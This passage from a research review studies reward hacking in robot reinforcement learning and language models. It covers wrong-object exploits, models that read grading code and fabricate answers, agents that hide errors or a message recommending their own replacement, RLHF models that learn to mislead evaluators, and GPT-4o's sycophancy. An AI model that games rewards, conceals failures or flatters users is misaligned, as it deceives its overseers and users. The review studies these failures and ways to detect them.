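The formula predicted these changes only approximately. Given the reward gain that Robometer training achieved, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average rises across the eight Robometer runs, including three repeat runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the second starting policy, the formula predicted the rise in wrong-object failures almost exactly (3.9 points against a measured 3.8) but only half of the rise in success. One reason is that the formula can only reweight behaviour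 the policy already shows, whereas training all the parameters can also create new behaviour.

A more restricted experiment fits the theory better. The policy generates each movement from random noise, so the researchers froze the network and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. Training could therefore only shift probability between existing behaviours. Some runs reached the stage where success falls. In one, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 rollouts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. When the reward was the simulator's measurement instead, the same setup reached 54 successes.

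Across 26 such settings, covering both of the paper's tasks, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. This correlation measures how well the predictions identify which behaviours grow. It doesn't test whether they can predict how far training will go, because the researchers set the optimisation strength in each prediction to match the reward gain that training achieved. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the full set of 29 settings.

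### Why accuracy and rising success both mislead

Robometer passed both checks a developer would normally make. It separated successes from failures, and training improved the success rate. A randomly chosen success from the first starting policy scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But a success scored higher than a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

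The overall figure is a weighted average, so the many easy failures hide how Robometer scores the few that look like progress. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, and successes scored above the other 83% of failures 91% of the time. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall figure would still have been 76%.

The success rate is misleading because the starting policy had many low-scoring failures, which training could turn into either successes or wrong-object failures. In five Robometer runs from the second starting policy, 302 of these failures became successes on the same test seeds, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Someone watching the success rate would see it improve steadily, without knowing that a correct reward would have improved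 it more.

The researchers also used Robometer to rescore recorded rollouts with different instructions. With the unrelated instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01. With the instruction to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, while those that had opened the top one scored 0.60. Robometer recognised that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

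### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

The strongest test of the theory used a second task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The researchers predicted the results for three arrangements of the cubes before training on them.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. If training made it favour one position, it would more often stack whichever cube was there, target or decoy. A wrong-object stack therefore competed mainly with a correct stack, not with every other rollout. When the decoy was a similar red to the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the arm had used.

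With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, Robometer gave wrong stacks a mean reward of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and Robometer training raised them from 20% to 69% of rollouts. Training on the simulator's verdict instead eliminated wrong stacks. When the researchers swapped the cubes, Robometer gave higher rewards for the second position, which now held the target. They predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

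In the third arrangement, the target was in the first position, and the decoy was near-red in some rollouts and blue in others. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and Robometer's scores, averaged over the two colours, favoured the target's position. The researchers therefore predicted an improvement with both decoys. If the policy could have learned a separate response to each colour, the formula would have predicted relatively more wrong stacks with the near-red decoy. Wrong stacks again fell to zero. Learning carried over between cases in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment too, where an update on one problem affected the others.

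These results support the theory but also show that applying it requires judgment. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks had a mean reward of 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all rollouts, so the simple rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase in wrong stacks. To predict the result correctly, the researchers had to know which behaviours the policy would trade against each other, which they learned by studying its rollouts.

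### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If wrong-object failures grow because they earn too much reward, a repair has to remove that reward. In simulation, the researchers did this without labelling any rollouts. After each rollout, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place and left the robot and the named object where they were. They then re-rendered the camera images and scored them with the same Robometer model. In the new images, an arm that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing.

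The mean reward of the drawer policy's wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The reward for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement where the exploit had reached 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

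Two controls help explain why this worked. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, and in stacking it left between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 rollouts. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm was worse than doing nothing, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successful drawer rollouts. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 rollouts.

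The repair requires a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore objects to earlier positions. It can produce a better policy for a real robot, as the Franka trials show, but it does not work directly on rollouts recorded on hardware.

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for language models. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

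λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}.

If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, λ is how much higher the reward for agreement is. With this penalty, the ideal trained policy agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. Of all policies that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting policy.

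Shapira and colleagues have not tested this penalty, but an earlier experiment supports the general approach. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and measured how much the feedback depended on whether the user claimed to like the poem. As n increased to 32 in best-of-n sampling, this dependence grew with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one.

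An agreement detector is itself a learned proxy, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against it could exploit its errors. It must also identify agreement that a user's or model's wording only implies. Detection was easier in *CriticHack* because the simulator provided the exact position of every drawer and cube.

### Checking a reward before training

Developers can also use the formula to check a robot reward before training. They collect rollouts from the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and score all the rollouts with the proposed reward. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the rollouts they compete with, developers should expect them to increase. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts per study, few enough for a person to label by hand from video if there is no simulator. One training run took 5,040.

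The table shows all nine studies that used this check. The competing rollouts are all rollouts for the drawer task and the correct stacks for the stacking task.

| Study | Reward | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, competing rollouts | Wrong-object rollouts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
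| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |
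| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The check's nine predictions were all correct, if an increase means more wrong-object failures than the control reward produced. The researchers made seven of them before training, all except those for Robometer on the two drawer policies. On videos of the real arm under the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged it there too.

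Nine correct predictions are encouraging, but they come from only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The exploit was also easy to find in both tasks: in one, the upper drawer was already partly open, and in the other, half of the 48 demonstrations used to train the stacking policy showed the arm stacking the decoy. If the starting policy rarely touches the wrong object, a few hundred rollouts might contain too few examples to give a reliable mean.

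The size of the reward gap also predicts the size of the increase poorly. The second drawer policy had a larger gap than the first, yet its wrong-object failures rose by only 3.8 points. The theory is exact only for very weak optimisation, and a reward that passes the check could still have a few extremely high-scoring failures that dominate as optimisation continues.

Finally, the check covers only failures that someone has thought to label. Researchers knew to look for wrong-object failures and agreement with false beliefs. An exploit that nobody has named would be counted among the successes or the other failures, and one that the starting policy never produces would not appear in the sample.

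## Physical limits, number of trials and prior knowledge

Training can only reinforce an exploit that occurs in a rollout. Physical robots should produce fewer exploits than language models because the hardware rules out some behaviour, physical trials are slow, and a robot policy usually has no information about how its reward works.

### What hardware limits rule out

Engineers limit a robot's movements mainly to avoid breaking it. Ibarz and colleagues describe precautions for robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. Before each movement, software samples possible actions and rejects any that would take the arm outside the space above the bin. It can also limit the arm's speed, and a force sensor can stop the arm when it hits something. Walking robots can shut down in response to excessive torque, sudden acceleration or an imminent collision between their own parts.

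These limits remove exploits that depend on speed, force or unusual positions. The arm that learned to force its disabled gripper open by striking it against a box would probably have triggered a force stop. But many exploits involve no unusual movement, so limits on movement can't distinguish them from successes. For example, opening the upper drawer takes about as much force and reach as opening the middle one, and a toy monkey hanging just above a towel is well inside the permitted space.

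Wear may also make exploits harder to learn, because training reinforces only what keeps working. On one robot, wear to the gripper's fingers lowered a grasping policy's performance by 5% within 800 grasps. An exploit that relied on a precise contact could become less reliable in the same way, whereas a coding agent that overwrites a test file passes every time. However, physical setups can also change in unplanned ways. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their lab switched off for part of the night, which left some camera images very dark. A reward computed from such images could contain errors that no one had tested for.

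### How many attempts a real robot makes

Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that resets on physical robots often require a purpose-built mechanism or manual labour, and that measuring the reward often requires special instruments.

Google's QT-Opt grasping system is an example of large-scale robot training. Seven robots, supervised by one person, practised around the clock over a few months on about 1,000 objects. The policy learned from roughly 500,000 recorded grasps and then succeeded on 86% of attempts with unfamiliar objects. Another 28,000 grasps, collected while training continued, raised this to 96%. Labelling so many attempts by hand would have been expensive, so an automatic check assigned the reward using the gripper's position and a comparison of camera images.

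Most robots get far less practice. Luo and colleagues recorded between 18,000 and 50,000 steps for each of nine assembly and handover tasks, at ten steps per second. Dividing these counts by the maximum length of an attempt gives the minimum number of attempts, which ranges from 120 to 417 depending on the task. The steps took up only about half of the training time, and resets, pauses and computation took up much of the rest. The slowest task to learn, fitting a timing belt, took six hours.

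In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint robot hand mounted on an arm. For simple tasks such as picking up a cube, reinforcement learning took about 8,000 steps, or less than seven minutes of movement at 20 steps per second. The longest task, opening a drawer, putting an object inside and closing the drawer, took about 50,000 steps. Each run still took hours of work with the real robot, so the researchers trained each policy only once.

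The number of attempts in a language model training run varies widely. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, small models learned simple text games from batches of 16 starting positions, with four attempts at each. If each of the 200 training epochs used one batch, a run contained 12,800 attempts.

| Training run | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, grasping from a bin | About 500,000, then 28,000 more | A few months on seven robots |
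| Luo and colleagues, top panel of a shelf | At least 120 | 1 hour |
| Luo and colleagues, picking up and inserting a USB plug | At least 417 | 2.5 hours |
| Yin and colleagues, picking up a cube | At least 27 | 7 minutes of movement |
| Yin and colleagues, full drawer task | At least 24 | 42 minutes of movement |
| *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, one text game | About 12,800 | Computing time only |

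Robots sometimes get more attempts than language models. QT-Opt had about 40 times as many as the text-game run, although a large developer's post-training run can be far bigger than the text-game run. Ibarz and colleagues write that learning to walk often takes tens of millions of samples, which could mean months of collection on a real robot. Simulation removes most of the difference in attempts between robots and language models, since simulators can run orders of magnitude faster than real time and in many copies at once.

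### Do fewer attempts mean fewer exploits?

If an exploit has a probability p of appearing in any one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives this chance for four training runs of roughly the sizes above.

| Probability per attempt | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | 12,800 attempts | 528,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
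| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 12% | 99.5% |

A small number of attempts therefore protects well against rare exploits but hardly at all against common ones. In *CriticHack*'s drawer task, 14% of the starting policy's attempts were wrong-object failures. At that rate, 30 attempts would have a 99% chance of including at least one such failure. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and p is fixed, but p changes as the policy learns. One occurrence may also be too few for the policy to learn the exploit.

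However, some algorithms, including QT-Opt and HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues' system), store past attempts and learn from them repeatedly. In the last phase of QT-Opt's training, the algorithm processed up to 480 stored steps for every new one. A stored false positive can influence many updates, so the number of attempts understates how strongly training optimises the reward.

Human help also narrows the search. When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections, the policy failed completely on all three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of attempts at inserting a memory card and in none at assembling a car dashboard. With the usual demonstrations and corrections, the positions the arm visited while inserting the card gradually formed a funnel around the demonstrated routes.

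Yin and colleagues restrict the search further. They freeze a policy that imitates 15 to 30 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adds only small corrections to its movements. For the hand, these corrections combine three coordinated finger patterns instead of moving all 16 joints independently. The hand may move only within the range of positions in the demonstrations, excluding the most extreme 1% at each end, plus a 2 cm margin. A person takes over when the hand is about to leave this space or has dropped the object.

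With so little freedom, a policy is unlikely to find an exploit that looks nothing like the demonstrated task, though it could still find one that closely resembles it, such as opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues' reward classifiers made some errors, but the trained robots still assembled a motherboard and the computer then booted, which exploiting the classifier could not have achieved. The small number of attempts may have helped, but so may the human corrections and the extra training examples that the researchers collected to fix the classifier's errors.

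### When the exploit is easier to find than the task

Fewer attempts can even make exploits more likely, if the policy finds the exploit before the intended behaviour. The text games in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* include an example. They come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. In five of the nine games, the reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

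In the game Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. All of them played badly before training and learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a reward of about 22 this way, while their hidden score ended near zero.

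Completing laps would have given at least as much reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that the researchers did not train on the game, followed the track and averaged a reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The smaller models kept using the exploit because they found it immediately and never tried a full lap. More varied attempts could therefore have prevented this exploit.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The paper also describes this as a failure to explore. That explanation seems less convincing here, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so more exploration would not teach the model to avoid it.

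The researchers tried several remedies on one or more of the games. They gave the model credit for individual steps, showed it more of its own history, rewarded randomness in its output and prompted it to explore. None of these removed the exploits, and the exploration prompt only delayed the shortcut. Strongly rewarding randomness made the model's output incoherent.

A third game, Island Navigation, suggests how a safety limit could distort learning. The model loses a point for every step, and walking into water ends the attempt. Most of the smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, because a short failure lost fewer points than a long one. This was not an exploit, because the reward matched the designers' aim and the behavior scored poorly on it. But a robot that loses reward for every step could similarly learn to trigger its own safety stop, unless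 it also loses reward for stopping early.

### Exploits that a model can read about

A language model can sometimes read the program that scores it, even when its task isn't coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an attempt by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at a data-entry job that included summarising an article whose file was empty. The model opened the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of each answer, and made up a summary in the right format. Its prior knowledge of scoring programs let it do this without any earlier attempts.

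This job is one of eight settings in which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models. In two others, the model has to solve easy or hard programming problems when one unit test is wrong. The remaining five do not involve programming:

- A customer service agent can withhold a link for rating its performance from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends a better email assistant.
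- A sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.
- A multiple-choice question comes with the information that a particular wrong answer will score highly.
- Another question offers a choice between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one without it.

In two of these settings, the researchers measured exploitation as a difference between matched cases. For example, the email assistant also sees a message recommending a better assistant for the chat program Slack. The researchers measured how much more often it hides the message about its own replacement than the one about Slack.

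Every commercial model exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The researchers deliberately made the exploits easy, so the results show how readily a model uses an exploit, not how well it can find one.

Prior knowledge can also help prevent exploits. When the prompt included an instruction not to use the exploit, exploitation rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but the effect was smaller in programming. A robot policy that takes no instructions cannot benefit from such a warning. The method also requires developers to know the exploit in advance.

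### Capability and reasoning

An older result suggests that more capable systems exploit rewards more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents on flawed rewards, varying factors such as network size and training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

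Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. They compared four pairs of models with public weights, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model's exploit rate was always higher than the first's, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, the first of which had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the three settings that the paper counts as coding.

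The increase has at least three possible explanations. The training included programming problems, so it may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have taught a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Some of the increase may also come from greater competence, because the earlier models often could not get far enough in the data-entry job to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models' training data, and their comparison does not separate these causes. For the OLMo pair, the second stage also included training on preferences, so reinforcement learning was not the only difference.

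Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. The researchers compared low and high reasoning settings on six models, which for three of them meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six exploited more overall on the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model exploited less often in at least one test environment when it reasoned for longer. The two Claude models had their highest exploitation rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. Longer reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it may also give the model a chance to reconsider using it.

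The text games provide less evidence of exploitation without training than their headline result suggests. Without training on the games, GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13 in Absent Supervisor. But the prompt listed only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, with no mention of a goal, the reward or the penalty. The models also took the short path when the supervisor was present and the penalty applied, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

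Good hidden scores can be accidental too. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Some of what looked like exploitation without training therefore happened because the model had not been told the task.

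### Robots that practise in simulation or start with knowledge

A policy that makes few attempts on real hardware may still have searched extensively if it trained elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy that learned from simulated images with QT-Opt's algorithm. It succeeded in 70% of real grasps without any real training data, and in 91% after 5,000 real grasps. Reaching 91% had previously taken more than 500,000 real grasps. The policy needed far fewer because it had done most of its searching in simulation, where a policy can also exploit the simulator's errors. Training in a world model likewise moves the search off real hardware, and the policy can exploit the model's errors, as the humanoid did when it made a box fly into its hand.

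Pretraining also weakens the argument. A vision-language-action model starts with knowledge of objects and instructions, and has often learned a range of movements from demonstrations. It does not need thousands of random attempts to discover how to open a drawer, so it also needs fewer attempts to discover a wrong behaviour, such as opening a different drawer. This knowledge differs from a coding agent's knowledge of graders. A robot policy that sees only camera images and an instruction cannot read the code that calculates its reward, but it can easily produce behaviour that closely resembles success.

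Jiang and colleagues' training runs in a world model provide some evidence that pretrained policies exploit the model's errors. But the experiments compared training methods, not policies with and without pretraining, so they do not show whether pretraining made these errors easier to exploit. To find out, researchers would have to train both kinds of policy on the same flawed reward and count how many attempts each needed before the exploit became common.

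## What human evaluators can see and what their feedback costs

Evaluators can reward only what they notice in a rollout. Most rollouts that look successful are successful, so their approval is usually correct. But training reinforces whatever they approve of, including behaviour that only looks right from the camera's position or in the few minutes they have to judge it. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the evaluators.

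### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots and agents that play video games. The evaluators compared clips that lasted only one or two seconds. They could pick the better clip, mark a tie or decline to choose.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object in the video. A single camera image contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth. OpenAI published a video of the behavior but no figures on how often it happened before or after the fix.

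The same post describes a task that went well, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

The 900 pairs of clips total 30 to 60 minutes of video, or about 1% of the robot's experience. The reward model had to estimate the reward for the rest. This becomes risky if people stop giving feedback while the policy is still changing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a policy for the video game Pong that learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points. Feedback had ended early, and the reward model overestimated the reward for situations that nobody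 had judged.

More comparisons would probably have prevented the endless rallies, because people could have marked them as bad. They would not have helped with the grasping robot, because as long as the evaluators saw it from the same angle, each additional comparison could have reinforced the mistake.

### Hidden errors and needless proof

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of feedback from people who see only part of what happens. Let s be everything that happens in a rollout, G(s) its true total reward and O(s) what the evaluator observes. Several different rollouts may produce the same observation. The evaluator gives each possible rollout s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)) and judges by the average:

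G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

If people's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these averages as scores, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G. The policy then maximises how good its rollouts look to evaluators on average.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong, both measured against the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better than the best policy, and evaluators overestimate its rollouts by more on average.
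- **Overjustification.** The policy is worse than the best policy, but evaluators underestimate its rollouts by less. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

In the main example, a software agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation earns another 10, while a failed one loses 5. The agent can also suppress the installation's error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

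If the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver or hidden a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. The first outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator values the log at their average, −2. A hidden failure therefore looks 3 points better than it is. It also looks better than an openly logged failure, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

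The table shows the average value of three policies in two situations. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver | First situation: true value | First situation: apparent value | Second situation: true value | Second situation: apparent value |
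|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the best policy logs its errors, but the policy that hides them looks better, which is called deceptive inflation. With these rewards, logging errors looks better only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6.

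Greater suspicion causes a different problem in the second situation. The agent should stop after the driver because the installation will probably fail, but the evaluator would take the silent log as a sign of concealment. The policy that looks best to the evaluator therefore attempts the installation and logs the likely failure. This behavior, called overjustification, shows that the agent has hidden nothing but scores 3.5 points lower than stopping.

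Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view by accounting for the evaluator's beliefs in reward learning. In four test cases with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF always chose a wrong policy, while the corrected version chose the best one in three. It failed in the first situation above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparisons of logs cannot reveal how people value those two cases separately. The correction also requires knowing exactly what evaluators believe, which developers of real systems do not know.

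The grasping robot fits this theory. The evaluators saw the same picture for two different positions of the hand and assumed it was in the better one. The white lines made the two positions look different, so nobody had to model the evaluators' beliefs.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Even evaluators who have all the evidence may not have time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge language models' output from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could consult the model's argument and the source passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their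 own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The programming result therefore comes from an imitation of human checking, which is not RLHF in the strict sense.

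The table's false positive rates are the percentages of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
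| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, but the wrong ones were harder to recognise. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, or included made-up evidence that was irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more persuasive. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognise as wrong.

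The evaluators checked the model's programs at least as carefully after training as before, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were the cause. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

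In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded language models only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs. Misleading strategies, including fabrication, became substantially more common, because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, honest or not. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account improved both persuasiveness and behaviour.

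People can be easy to persuade even without such training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people taking a quiz for a reward and was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade them. The quiz-takers' accuracy rose when Claude argued for the right answer and fell when it argued for a wrong one. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank over repeated conversations.

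### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

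The update included a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. This explanation agrees with the theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

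Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward came from the same ratings. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too. Unlike the people who judged the grasping robot, these users saw the model's entire answer, but they could not see whether following its advice would help them.

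### What a judgment costs

The backflip needed so little human time partly because the robot was simulated. A physical robot would need 70 hours to collect the same experience, and someone would usually have to be nearby. *AutoEval* (2025) describes the conventional evaluation of a robot policy, in which a person supervises the robot for the whole session, resets the scene between attempts and scores each one. *R2S-Eval* (2026) measured this work for six policies and found that operator time grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials.

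Sharing robots does not necessarily solve this problem. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that remote access and laboratory networks allow more trials in total but do not make each trial cheaper. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) uses several low-cost arms side by side under light supervision, but people still reset the scenes and do much of the scoring. AutoEval replaces the operator with a learned reset policy and a success classifier. The reset policy needs roughly 100 demonstrations, which typically take less than two hours to collect.

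Training with human corrections requires even closer attention. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that operators who must watch continuously, as in Luo and colleagues' system, get tired, react at inconsistent speeds and are expensive. Their own system compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration and guides the arm back when it strays or gets stuck. On five of six tasks, it reached 100% success at least as quickly as training with human corrections. However, people still labelled each attempt a success or a failure.

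People can judge a robot with little effort if the task is easy to see. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), online crowd workers decided which of two situations was closer to a robot's goal. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. Both robots started with about 10 human demonstrations. They did not need regular resets, although someone had to free the bowl from a corner roughly every half hour.

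The workers received $0.50 for 12 questions, which took about two minutes. At that speed, 453 answers take about 75 minutes, so the robot's eight hours of practice required far less human attention than conventional supervision would. The answers affected only where the robot explored. The policy learned from the positions the robot reached, so a wrong answer could waste the robot's time but could not cause a failure to be treated as a success.

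Evaluating text requires no operator or shared machine, but judging it can cost far more than judging a robot's behavior, as the table shows. The table excludes the cost of running robots and computers.

| Judgment | Time per judgment | Pay per judgment | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which clip of a simulated robot or game is better (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | Less than 1 cent, at the US minimum wage | Contractors with a task description of one or two sentences |
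| Which situation is closer to a real robot's goal (Balsells and colleagues) | About 10 seconds | About 4 cents | Crowd workers |
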